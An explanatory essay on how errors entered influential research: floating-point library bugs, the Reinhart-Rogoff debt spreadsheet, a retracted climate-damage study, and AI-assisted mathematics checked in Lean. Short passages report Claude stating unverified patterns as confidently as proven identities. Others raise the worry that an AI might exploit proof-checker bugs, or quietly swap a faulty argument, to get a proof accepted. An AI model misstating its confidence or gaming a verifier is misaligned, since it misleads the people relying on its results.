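For the inputs 0.0001, 1 and 0.0001, one of SciPy's functions returned about −4.8 trillion, while two other libraries gave 1.0009. Users had been reporting inaccuracies in the function since 2013.

FPDiff found 655 discrepancies. In 328 of them, the libraries all indicated a problem but in different ways, so the researchers set these aside. They inspected the other 327 by hand and traced 150 to 125 separate bugs. By the time they published, developers had fixed 30, acknowledged another 25 and said they already knew about 9.

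Not all of these bugs were silent. In 17 cases a function never finished running, and only 13 bugs involved libraries giving clearly different numbers for an ordinary calculation. Another 27 could hide an earlier failure. Programs use the value "not a number" to mark an invalid result, such as zero divided by zero. When SciPy had to calculate the factorial of "not a number", it returned 0, so the warning disappeared. Developers discussed the problem for nearly a month before correcting it.

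Researchers often check a numerical function by running the same method with more digits. This can reveal rounding errors, but both runs will share any mistake in the method. Comparing separate libraries can catch such mistakes. *Comparative Verification of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions* (2022) describes a similar comparison between an online reference work and computer algebra systems. The comparison uncovered several faults in Mathematica, including a crash that developers traced to a version released more than four years before the version that fixed it.

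FPDiff would not have found Mathematica's determinant error, because it does not test functions that work on matrices. It can also miss a function because the function is inaccurate. For example, it left a function from the JavaScript library jmat out of a group where it belonged, because the function's answers to the easy inputs were too far from those of the group's other functions.

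## Errors in policy research: public debt in 2010 and climate damage in 2024

Two influential policy studies gave wrong results even though the software had worked correctly. In 2010 two Harvard economists averaged a column of growth rates with a formula that stopped five rows too soon. In 2024 three climate researchers estimated the cost of global warming from data that wrongly showed an economic collapse in Uzbekistan. Politicians cited the first result to argue for cutting public spending, and a network of central banks built the second into its climate scenarios.

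### The 90 percent threshold

Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff presented their paper, "Growth in a Time of Debt", to the American Economic Association in January 2010. They sorted the years from 1946 to 2009 in 20 rich countries into four groups, according to the size of each country's public debt relative to its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year. They reported that growth averaged 4.1 percent a year when debt was no more than 30 percent of GDP and 2.8 percent in each of the two middle groups. When debt exceeded 90 percent of GDP, they found that economies shrank by an average of 0.1 percent a year.

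Governments were then arguing over whether to keep borrowing to revive their economies after the financial crisis or to cut spending and raise taxes, a policy known as austerity. A threshold of 90 percent was easy to remember and seemed to mark the point where borrowing became dangerous. *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013) describes how widely politicians used it. George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, and Olli Rehn, the European Commission's leading economic official, often cited the work. Reinhart testified about it to the budget committee of the US House of Representatives in 2011. In 2013 the House passed Republican Paul Ryan's budget plan, which cited the paper as its only evidence that high debt slows growth and called that evidence "conclusive".

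### Failed attempts to reproduce the result

Some economists complained early on that they could not check the figures. A reader's comment on Econbrowser's *Reinhart and Rogoff defend themselves* (2013) quotes one of them, Dean Baker, who wrote in July 2010 that Reinhart and Rogoff had refused to share their data. In the post itself, the economist James Hamilton defends them, pointing out that an archived copy of Reinhart's website offered the country data in October 2010. Both accounts could be true, since the archived copy dates from three months after Baker's complaint.

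Other economists tried and failed to reproduce the results from public figures, according to the Lowy Institute. The spreadsheets posted online listed debt and growth for each country, but Herndon and colleagues explain that the files did not identify the exact series, years and methods behind the published averages.

Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, took a course in which Michael Ash and Robert Pollin had for 14 years required every student to try to reproduce a published paper. He expected to get the same numbers and then challenge what they meant, according to a Reuters report quoted in the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013). When the numbers didn't match, he blamed himself first, as Nicely had when his count of primes came out wrong. "My heart sank," he recalls in the BBC's *Reinhart, Rogoff...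 and Herndon*, because he thought a student was likelier to have made the mistake than two well-known professors. Ash and Pollin also thought the mistake was probably his until the end of the semester, when he had checked his work repeatedly and still could not explain the difference.

Herndon asked the Harvard economists three times for their full documentation. On 4 April 2013, Reinhart emailed him the working spreadsheet and told him to publish whatever he found (Pollin 2014, *Response to Charges Concerning the Herndon/Ash/Pollin Replication of Reinhart and Rogoff*). Herndon, Ash and Pollin posted their critique 11 days later.

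Anyone with the spreadsheet could find the faulty formula with little more than a click on the right cell. Readers without it may still have been able to detect the error from the paper's table for the years since 1790, which, according to INET's *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism*, listed each country's average growth. The same formula mistake affected the overall averages for that period. A reader who averaged the printed columns by hand would probably have got different answers, but apparently nobody reported doing so in three years. There is no sign that economists used to make such checks routinely and then stopped.

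### The formula, the missing years and the weights

The growth rates for the 20 countries were in rows 30 to 49 of the spreadsheet, but the formula averaged only rows 30 to 44. This left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Omitting Austria and Denmark did not affect the average for high debt, because their debts never exceeded 90 percent of GDP in those years. Belgium's debt exceeded that level for 25 years, longer than any other country's, during which its economy grew by an average of 2.6 percent a year.

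Herndon and his professors also found problems with two choices the economists had made. Reinhart and Rogoff had left out Australia and Canada for 1946–50 and New Zealand for 1946–49. In those years, all three countries had debts above 90 percent of GDP, and each economy grew on average. New Zealand's growth in its four missing years was 7.7, 11.9, −9.9 and 10.8 percent. The only high-debt year left for New Zealand was 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6 percent.

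The third problem was the weighting. Reinhart and Rogoff first averaged the years within each country and then averaged the countries, so each country counted equally however long its debt had been high. Britain had 19 such years, from 1946 to 1964, with average growth of 2.4 percent. If New Zealand's single year and Britain's 19 were the only data, the two methods would give:

Equal weight per country: (−7.6 + 2.4) ÷ 2 = −2.6 percent

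Equal weight per year: (−7.6 + 19 × 2.4) ÷ 20 = 1.9 percent

The same method could also distort the averages for groups with less debt. In the data going back to 1790, Norway was in the 60 to 90 percent group for only one year, 1946, when its economy grew by 10.2 percent as it recovered from the German occupation. That year counted as much as Spain's 47 years in the group, which raised the group's average and made the drop in growth above 90 percent look steeper.

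Counting every year equally has drawbacks too. One year's growth tends to resemble the next year's, so Britain's 19 years are not 19 separate pieces of evidence, as Herndon and his professors acknowledge. In their first reply, which INET published, Reinhart and Rogoff objected that a few countries with long spells of high debt would dominate the average. Belgium, Greece and Britain would indeed account for 57 percent of it together. But Reinhart and Rogoff's own method gave one bad year in New Zealand a seventh of the total weight.

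Herndon and colleagues calculated what each problem did to average growth above the 90 percent threshold, alone and in combination:

| Problems present in the calculation | Average growth above 90% |
|---|---|
| None (all the data, equal weight per year) | 2.2% |
| Formula error | 1.9% |
| Missing years | 1.9% |
| Equal weight per country | 1.9% |
| Formula error and missing years | 1.7% |
| Formula error and equal weight per country | 1.4% |
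| Missing years and equal weight per country | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three, plus a copying slip | −0.1% |

The copying slip changed New Zealand's growth figure from −7.6 to −7.9 percent. Each of the three main problems alone lowers the average by only 0.3 points, but together they lower it by 2.2, mostly because of New Zealand. New Zealand's growth averages 2.6 percent over all five of its high-debt years, and giving it the same weight as Britain then distorts the result very little. When only 1951 is counted, its average is −7.6 percent. In a group of seven countries, that change alone lowers the result by about 1.5 points.

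The formula error attracted most of the attention. In *The Excel Depression*, Krugman (2013) asked whether a spreadsheet coding error had destroyed the economies of the Western world. But Pollin agreed with Rogoff that the formula error alone would have left nothing of substance to discuss.

### What the economists conceded

Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula error within a day and called it "a significant lapse". They denied choosing data to suit their argument, and said that at the time they had only just obtained New Zealand's figures for the years around the war and had not yet checked whether these were comparable with later ones. A commentator in The Daily Beast's *Rogoff and Reinhart respond* found this convincing because the two had since published research that used the missing data. Herndon and his professors were not convinced, because Reinhart and Rogoff had kept the United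 States for 1946–49, when demobilisation shrank its economy by an average of 2 percent a year, and had not explained why those years were usable and the excluded ones were not.

The economists also argued that critics had chosen the wrong number. Reinhart and Rogoff (2013), in *Responding to Our Critics*, wrote that in public they had only ever used medians, or middle values, which extreme cases such as New Zealand in 1951 affect less. But the formula error and the missing years had affected the medians as well. Ten days later the two issued a correction:

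| Median growth | Debt 60–90% of GDP | Debt above 90% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2010 | 2.9% | 1.6% | 1.3 points |
| Reinhart and Rogoff's correction, equal weight per country | 2.9% | 2.5% | 0.4 points |
| Herndon and colleagues, equal weight per year | 2.9% | 2.3% | 0.6 points |

The correction therefore removed most of the difference even when Reinhart and Rogoff used the measure and the weighting they preferred.

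Growth was still somewhat lower at high levels of debt. Reinhart and Rogoff pointed to a fuller study they had published in 2012, which put it at 2.4 percent above the threshold and 3.5 percent below. Even one point matters, they argued, because periods of high debt last 23 years on average, by which time output would be roughly 25 percent below its earlier trend. (Compounding gives about 20 percent, which is still a large loss.)

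Growth did not drop suddenly when debt passed 90 percent of GDP, however. When Herndon and his professors split the high-debt group in two, average growth was 2.4 percent for debts between 90 and 120 percent of GDP and 1.6 percent for larger ones. They report that Reinhart and Rogoff later accepted that there was no clear threshold. Averaging cannot show whether debt slows growth or slow growth increases debt, as when a recession reduces tax revenue. Reinhart and Rogoff thought recessions were unlikely to explain all the high-debt periods, because most lasted so long.

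The journal did not retract the paper when the errors came out. Retractions are rare in economics, according to Retraction Watch's *Influential Reinhart-Rogoff economics paper suffers spreadsheet error* (2013).

### Did the paper change policy?

Krugman wrote in June 2013 that the paper might have had more immediate influence on public debate than any earlier work in economics. Its influence on budgets is harder to establish. The economist Daniel Hamermesh told the BBC he did not think the paper had destroyed jobs, but said it had provided "an intellectual rationalisation" and that such ideas eventually affect what politicians do. The Independent called the finding a statistic that supporters of austerity could cling to, and an article from the Levy Institute described it as the justification they had wanted.

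Reinhart and Rogoff did not consistently support austerity. Econbrowser quotes Rogoff as saying in 2011 that years of austerity and recession in Europe's weaker economies were "just not tenable". It also cites a 2010 report that Reinhart had warned against the British Conservatives' planned cuts. But in a 2011 article for Bloomberg, they called debt of 90 percent of GDP an "important marker" and warned that current debts were a risk to growth. They say they never advised Ryan.

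Politicians who already wanted to cut spending had good reason to cite the paper, so the citations cannot show that anyone would have cut less without it. They do show that the number was useful in argument, and Herndon's correction changed that number the most. By then, governments had been pursuing austerity for about three years.

### One country in a global estimate

Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), published "The economic commitment of climate change" in Nature in April 2024. They estimated that further climate change would make the world's income 19 percent lower by the middle of the century than it would otherwise be, a loss of $38 trillion a year. If emissions remained high, the loss would reach 62 percent by 2100. These figures were about three times as high as earlier estimates.

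The result spread quickly. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, used it to update its scenarios of how climate change might affect the economy, according to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken*. The US government and the World Bank used the paper's analysis and data for financial planning, according to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*.

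Many earlier studies had compared the growth of whole countries with their weather. Kotz and his colleagues used regions within countries, about 20 per country on average, and allowed the weather in one year to affect growth for up to ten years afterwards. The regional figures came from a data set that Kotz and Wenz had helped compile.

Uzbekistan's figures from 2000 onwards came from the national statistics office, but those for 1995 to 1999 came from United Nations reports and had to be converted between currencies. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the conversion used market exchange rates, when it should have used rates that allow for differences in prices between countries. The two series were therefore inconsistent. In the combined data, Uzbekistan's GDP fell by almost 90 percent in 2000, and in 2010 it rose by more than 90 percent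 in some regions. According to World Bank figures, the country's annual growth over the past 40 years had ranged from −0.2 to 7.7 percent.

A false collapse in one country can affect the result because weather explains so little of the variation in growth. *Spatial correlation in economic analysis of climate change* (Schötz, 2025) reports that the study's statistical model accounted for 25.5 percent of that variation without climate variables and 29.1 percent with all of them. Like those who studied soot and daily deaths, the researchers were looking for a small effect amid much larger variation.

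An invented example shows how few bad records can distort a result. Of 10,000 yearly growth records, half come from years half a degree warmer than usual and half from years half a degree cooler. Growth averages 3 percent in both halves, so temperature has no effect. If ten warm-year records of 3 percent growth are replaced with falls of 87 percent, each is 90 points too low. The errors total 900 points, which lowers the average for the 5,000 warm-year records by 0.18 points. One degree of warming then appears to reduce growth by 0.18 points a year. If that loss recurred for 25 years, income would end up about 4 percent lower. If the ten false records had been in cool years, warming would have appeared to raise incomes.

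### Leaving out one country at a time

Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang found the fault by repeating the analysis with a different country left out each time. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss fell from 19 to 6 percent by 2050 and from 62 to 23 percent by 2100, which is close to earlier estimates. Leaving out any other country barely changed the result. They published their findings in Nature in August 2025 as *Data anomalies and the economic commitment of climate change* (Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang, 2025).

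The test needed only a computer and the study's public files. Comparing the study's growth figures for Uzbekistan with the World Bank's would have been even easier, but someone first had to suspect the Uzbekistan data. Hsiang told the Daily Herald it was not intuitive that a small country could have such influence in so much data.

One of Nature's reviewers found the paper well explained but admitted to having "a hard time in believing the results", which seemed too large. The reviewer did not suspect the cause, and approved the paper after an exchange with the authors. In July 2024, the authors and the journal corrected some figures that Nature had printed as decimals instead of percentages, but they did not notice the larger error.

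### The authors' new estimate

The Potsdam researchers accepted that the data were wrong and posted a new analysis on the day the critique appeared. They corrected Uzbekistan's figures and removed growth rates calculated across a change of data source. They also added a term to the model to allow for economic trends that had nothing to do with the climate. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) and its later questions and answers compare the results:

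| Projection for the middle of the century | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of global income | 19% | 17% |
| Likely range of that loss | 11–29% | 6–31% |
| Annual loss | $38 trillion | $32 trillion |
| Damage compared with the cost of limiting warming to 2°C | 6 times | 5 times |

The 2024 study had also given a 99 percent chance that by mid-century repairing the damage would cost more than building resilience. The new analysis lowered this to 91 percent, according to the Associated Press article *Researchers slightly lower study's estimate of drop in global income* (2025). Kotz told the AP that the heart of the study was unchanged.

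Hsiang objected that the estimate had stayed near 17 percent only because the researchers had changed the model as well as the data. He told the Daily Herald that altering an experiment until it gave the desired answer was "antithetical to the scientific method". PIK replied that every change answered a point the critics had raised, and that the new model was less sensitive to Uzbekistan. Without that country, the new model's estimates fell within the main range of uncertainty, but this is only mildly reassuring because that range begins at 6 percent.

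The figures of 6 and 17 percent measure different things. Leaving out Uzbekistan tests how much the result depends on that country, but a final estimate should include it with correct data. PIK's summary gives only the combined effect of correcting the data and adding the new controls, so readers cannot tell how far correcting the data alone would have lowered the estimate.

### Regions that rise and fall together

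Christof Schötz, of the Technical University of Munich and PIK itself, raised a separate objection. The study had multiplied its number of observations by using regions instead of countries, and it treated the regions as independent. But regions of the same country tend to boom and slump together. Schötz looked at the part of each region's growth that the model could not explain. The average correlation was 0.65 between regions of the same country, where 1 would mean that they moved in perfect step. It was about zero between regions of different countries, though 0.30 when both countries were in the European Union.

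In a simple average, twenty regions with a correlation of 0.65 contain as much information as 20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.65), or about 1.5, independent regions. The calculation for the study's model is more complicated, but the consequence is similar. When Schötz allowed for the correlations, the effect of average temperature was no longer statistically significant. The damage under high emissions was distinguishable from the damage under low emissions by 2049 in the original study, but not before 2100 in the corrected version.

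In the air-pollution studies, S-Plus understated the uncertainty because of an approximation inside the program. In the climate-damage study, the researchers chose the method themselves. Their technique allowed for correlation between different years in one region, where Schötz found almost none, but not between different regions in the same year.

The revised analysis allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart, which is why its range is wider. PIK (2025) told Retraction Watch that this limit was based on an examination of the data, which showed correlations fading with distance. The analysis also included results with a limit of 1,000 kilometres or with regions grouped by country. Schötz was not satisfied, and his figures support his objection. Regions of the same country more than 1,000 kilometres apart had an average correlation of 0.66, about the same as for closer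 ones, while neighbouring regions in different countries had a correlation of only 0.17. Correlation may well fade with distance across all pairs, since distant regions are usually in different countries, but a limit of 500 kilometres still ignores many strong correlations within large countries.

### Retraction

Nature decided that the changes were too extensive for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. They and their institute, PIK, took "full responsibility" in *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) and thanked all four critics by name. Other researchers had cited the paper 168 times by then, according to Retraction Watch (2025).

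The authors promised to submit a new version for peer review, according to PIK's update to its original press release, but no peer-reviewed replacement appears to have been published. They maintain that climate change will do substantial economic damage, that this damage will exceed the cost of limiting warming, and that it will fall most heavily on poor countries. Other studies support these general conclusions, but the size of the loss, which made the paper famous, remains in dispute.

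The central banks' network did not withdraw its scenarios. It told users to "be aware of the retraction" when applying them, according to AEI's *A huge retraction, the usual playbook and reason for optimism*. The article, which is hostile to the study, argues that users should ignore those results.

According to a 2025 study in Nature, the atmosphere's growing demand for water had made droughts about 40 percent more severe. Nature retracted the study in September 2026 after its authors found that their code had mishandled dates, Retraction Watch reports in *Oxford researchers retract Nature paper on ‘atmospheric thirst’ for calculation errors*. The reviewers had not raised the problem, and the lead author expects the corrected figure to be slightly lower.

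### What access to data and code changed

The errors in the debt paper took 39 months to become public, and those in the climate paper took less than 16. Both papers were famous, and some specialists found their results hard to believe, so critics had good reason to examine them. The papers differed in what material critics could obtain.

Herndon spent a semester trying to reproduce the averages from public data. Once he had the working spreadsheet, he and his professors took 11 days to find the errors and publish them. The mistake was in the calculation, which Reinhart and Rogoff had not posted, although by their own account they had shared their data with hundreds of researchers and documented its sources with unusual care. Even after the critique appeared, according to Pollin, they preferred that Herndon's group not pass the spreadsheet on, so the group published its own data and calculations.

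By October 2024 anyone could download the climate researchers' data and code, with instructions for repeating the study, from *Data and code for "The economic commitment of climate change"* (2024). Bearpark and his colleagues could therefore rerun the analysis country by country, and Schötz could apply the authors' methods with a different grouping. Schötz also published the new code, and in August 2025 the authors added an updated version of their data and code (2025), so readers could examine both sides of the argument.

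Two papers are too few to measure the effect of access, and other cases show that access alone is not enough. The faulty chemistry script had been public for five years before a student noticed that its results varied. PIK says that the climate study's data went through peer review along with the paper. Somebody still has to check the results, although AI systems can now do part of the search for errors. Rerunning the climate researchers' code would have given 19 percent again, because the false figures were in the data files. The critics found the fault by changing the inputs.

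Access also lets an error spread, because researchers who use the same regional data for other purposes will inherit the false collapse unless they know about it. *Global inequalities in weather forecasts*, a study of who benefits from accurate forecasts, used national figures for Uzbekistan instead, in response to the critique.

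## AI as a source of unchecked results and as a checker

AI models can produce mathematics, programs and research reports faster than anyone can read them. Their mistakes often look like competent work, and people tend to miss them. But models can also easily recompute people's results, and they can write proofs that a small program checks step by step.

### Errors in a combinatorics project

Between June and August 2026, Jaideep Padhi of Purdue University used Anthropic's Claude to solve five problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. Doron Zeilberger and his collaborators had set the problems as public challenges. One was about Chomp, a game in which two players take turns biting pieces off a rectangular bar, and whoever takes the poisoned corner square loses. Zeilberger wanted a bar with at least three winning first moves, and Padhi and Claude found that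 the 10 × 42 bar has exactly three.

For *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (Padhi, 2026), Claude supplied the ideas, the proofs and all the code. Padhi, whose only mathematical training was one university calculus course, chose the problems, ran the programs and looked for mistakes. The paper describes some of what went wrong.

One program calculated a long sequence of numbers using polynomials whose degree limit Claude had derived from an incorrect bound. The sequence was right up to about its 104th term and wrong after that, so comparing the early terms with known values would not have revealed the error. Padhi found it by fitting a single rule to the whole sequence. In the Fibonacci sequence, for example, each term is the sum of the two before it, so a wrong 105th term would break the rule that the first 104 follow. Differencing a table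 exposes errors in much the same way.

Padhi's program also looked for such rules, by solving systems of equations. This requires exact fractions, but one step used floating-point division, which rounds. For example, 3x − y = 0 and x − y/3 = 0 are the same equation, so x = 1, y = 3 satisfies both. If a program replaces 1/3 with 0.333, the two equations differ slightly, and the only solution left is x = 0, y = 0. Padhi's program likewise found no solution however far he widened the search, the same result it would have given if no rule existed.

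Elsewhere the code truncated fractional coefficients to whole numbers and so rejected a correct rule. If each term should be 3/2 times the last, as in 4, 6, 9, a program that truncates 3/2 to 1 computes 4, 4, 4 and reports that the rule doesn't fit the data.

A wrong sign spoiled two days of output. Padhi traced it when he noticed that the results were off by exactly twice a known quantity, as happens when a program subtracts that quantity instead of adding it.

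One mistake resembled the S-Plus fault in the air-pollution studies. The program estimated a constant by extrapolating from a sequence and stopped too early, at 0.5212860373. The figure seemed to have settled but was wrong from the eighth significant digit. Padhi found the error only when he recomputed the constant from scratch, using more terms and a second extrapolation method with different assumptions. Both methods gave 0.52128605909.

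Claude also generalized from patterns too readily. In one family of Chomp positions, the computed values were 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and Claude proposed a formula that gave 11 as the next value, but the correct value is 12. According to Padhi, Claude reported patterns that had held five times in a row as confidently as identities it had verified algebraically.

Padhi writes that comparison with an independently known quantity exposed every error on his list and that inspection exposed none. This is slightly too sweeping, since the list includes programs that were only too slow, and people can notice that without a known value. It is also weak evidence about inspection in general, because the inspector was a beginner, and a specialist might have spotted the wrong bound by reading the code. The list also leaves out any errors that Padhi did not find.

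The checks took little work. Claude had reduced one problem to another in five steps, verifying each step only against the one before. A twenty-line script then compared the end of the chain with seven values that Padhi had obtained by other means, and all seven agreed. Padhi also tried new tools on solved problems before using them on open ones, and in this way found that a routine in a published algebra library failed on the examples in its own documentation. Before publishing, he corrected the errors he lists, so they delayed him but did not change the final results.

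### What Lean's kernel checks

Known values are little help in checking a proof, which usually has to cover infinitely many cases. Mathematicians have traditionally checked proofs by reading them, but a formal proof is written so that a computer program can check every step.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, all lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones. It limits how far the number of primes below any given value can stray from what mathematicians expect. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge published only a four-page note and the source code, not a paper. The code runs to 17 million lines in 175,187 files.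 A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish.

The code is in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics. Lean translates what the author writes into a long expression in which every step names the rule or earlier theorem it uses. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from that rule or theorem. Suppose a proof applies the rule "if a < b and b < c, then a < c" to conclude that 2 < 9. The kernel accepts the step if the proof supplies 2 < 5 and 5 < 9, but rejects it if the proof supplies 2 < 5 and 6 < 9, because the middle numbers don't match, even though both inequalities are true.

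A proof assistant's kernel checks every step of a proof, however long, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote it. But people still have to check that the theorem means what they think it means, that the proof assumes nothing it shouldn't, and that the kernel itself works.

### The statement

Lean can prove only the statement it is given. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. An obvious Lean version, which says that the two sides differ for all natural numbers a, b and c, is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

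The misstatement in this example would do no harm, because nobody could prove the false version. A misstatement that is true and easy to prove is more dangerous, because the kernel will correctly accept the proof and readers may think it proves a harder result.

Sometimes the code released with a paper does not include its main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Of 290 theorems that came with code, Xena found about 38 where the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code proved more, but a reader who saw that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

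A correct Lean proof also does not guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. In *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and found that the two arguments did not correspond. An AI that translates a faulty argument into Lean may repair or replace it to get the code accepted. If the theorem is stated correctly, the Lean proof still establishes it, but readers of the paper may be studying a different argument.

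The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually good case in this respect. There was no paper to disagree with the code, and the formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, reported it more than a year before anyone had a proof. It fits on one line. In ordinary notation:

If ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

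The negative even numbers are the well-understood zeros of the zeta function, and in ordinary mathematics the function has no value at 1. Specialists had examined this line and the definitions behind it, and neither Alpöge nor Claude could have shaped it to suit their proof.

Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most written by AI. According to Xena, it was hard to find anyone who had carefully checked them.

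### The axioms

Every proof starts from axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, but an author can add others, including the theorem itself, and then "prove" the theorem in one line. An author can also write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean will treat the gap as an axiom and continue.

Lean shows blue ticks beside a theorem it has accepted, even if the theorem depends on an earlier result that contains a "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof. A one-line command lists every axiom the theorem depends on. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference, any axiom besides the three standard ones needs an explanation.

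*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows that Lean's ticks can be misleading. Ilunga's colleagues at a security company used an AI model to review Lean's code and found a fault in how it split very long pieces of text. They exploited the fault to make Lean display ticks beside a nonsensical few-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The fault was outside the kernel, and listing the proof's axioms exposed the trick by showing an extra one.

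### When the kernel is wrong

Like any program, the kernel can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Kumar's proof contained no "sorry", Lean's marker for a gap, and the kernel accepted it.

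The disproof was worthless because it relied on a bug in Lean's kernel. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel simplified certain complicated definitions before checking them, and that some parts were lost in the process and never checked. A proof with an invalid expression hidden in one of those parts could establish anything. Three days later, another user reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour.

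Lean users had a safeguard for such cases, a second kernel called nanoda, which its author wrote separately and in a different programming language. But nanoda accepted the disproof too. It did check the part that the official kernel missed, but it had an unrelated bug that happened to let the invalid expression through. Nanoda's author had fixed this bug a week before the Lean report, but the copy that accepted the disproof was out of date.

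Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that the two unrelated bugs lined up so neatly, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. A third kernel, lean4lean, also had the official kernel's bug because its author had copied that part from the official version, much as Lardner's table-makers had copied one another's logarithms.

Lawrence Paulson, who has worked on proof checkers since the 1980s and writes the blog Machine Logic, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. He compared relying on an independent checker to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either. He would rather make kernels smaller, so that less can go wrong.

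De Moura, Lean's chief architect, partly answered him two days later. An OpenAI researcher had used a specialised AI to search the official kernel for further programming mistakes, and nanoda caught every one the AI found. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) confirms that at least one could have let a false proof past Lean's recommended checking procedure if the user had not also run an external checker. The search found bugs, not published false theorems, so Paulson's statement about the historical record still held. But the bugs show that a second kernel can catch errors that the first one misses.

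The developers then tried to make a kernel that could not accept a false proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduces con-leche, which Claude wrote under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that whatever it accepts is consistent with set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked that proof. A compiler bug could also make con-leche go wrong, so Breitner had AI translate it into another language, Rust, with a proof that the translation follows the same method. The Rust version, con-ron, uses a different compiler, which is unlikely to contain the same bug.

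AI is the reason for much of this effort. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner recalls that people had found very few serious kernel bugs in the years before 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. Some users worried that an AI might look for a bug to exploit instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner says he has not seen one do this in Lean without being told to.

### Checking the Riemann proof

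Volunteers began checking Alpöge's files within hours. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists the results from the first day at MIT:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| List the axioms | Only Lean's three standard ones |
| Compare the theorem with Mathlib's statement | They match |
| Official kernel, file by file | Accepted |
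| nanoda | Accepted in 28 minutes |
| con-leche | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| lean4lean | Accepted, after five files needed a higher limit on the number of steps |

These times are for large computers running 64 or 80 processes at once. Sutherland also tried the con-leche release that came with Lean, but it neither accepted nor rejected the proof because it did not support one kind of definition used there. The successful run used a newer version.

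On 21 November the Lean community certified that the statement and the proof were both correct. According to its joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled the code, and two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib. The kernels checked an exported copy of the proof that contained no runnable code, so malicious code hidden in the files could not have interfered.

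Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, started again from Alpöge's published archive. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that everything passed there too. The files also contain a proof of the generalised hypothesis for a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, which the same checks covered.

Both Rubinstein and Sutherland used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to run their checks, so the AI that had helped find the proof also helped test it. The kernels determined whether the proof passed. If Claude had judged the argument instead, its involvement in both steps would have been a serious weakness. Anyone with a big enough machine can repeat the runs from the published files without using AI.

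Five days after the first release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version that proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein ran it through six kernels, including con-leche and con-ron, and all six accepted it. The shorter proof is much easier to recheck, and mathematicians might eventually read it, though the result is no more certain in practice. There is also a 300,000-line edition intended for human readers.

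People could be sure that the theorem was true before they understood why. Rubinstein began a guide to the argument with help from three AI systems, and it grew to 265 pages within two days. The draft still relied on thirteen numbered statements that it did not prove, because the details were only in the Lean code. Mathematicians would normally have spent months reading such a proof before accepting it, so a human check was lost in this case. But Lean had checked every step, which human readers of long proofs rarely manage.

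### Research without a proof checker

Most research has no equivalent of a kernel. Padhi relied on comparisons with known values instead, and thinks that without supervision Claude would have produced "a confident and substantially incorrect document". He found it useful to have Claude design checks on its own output, including versions of a calculation that ought to fail. For example, Claude had derived a formula with two parts, and Padhi ran it both in full and with one part left out. If the shortened formula had matched the true counts every time, the full formula's success would not have been evidence for the omitted part. The shortened formula failed exactly where that part should have mattered.

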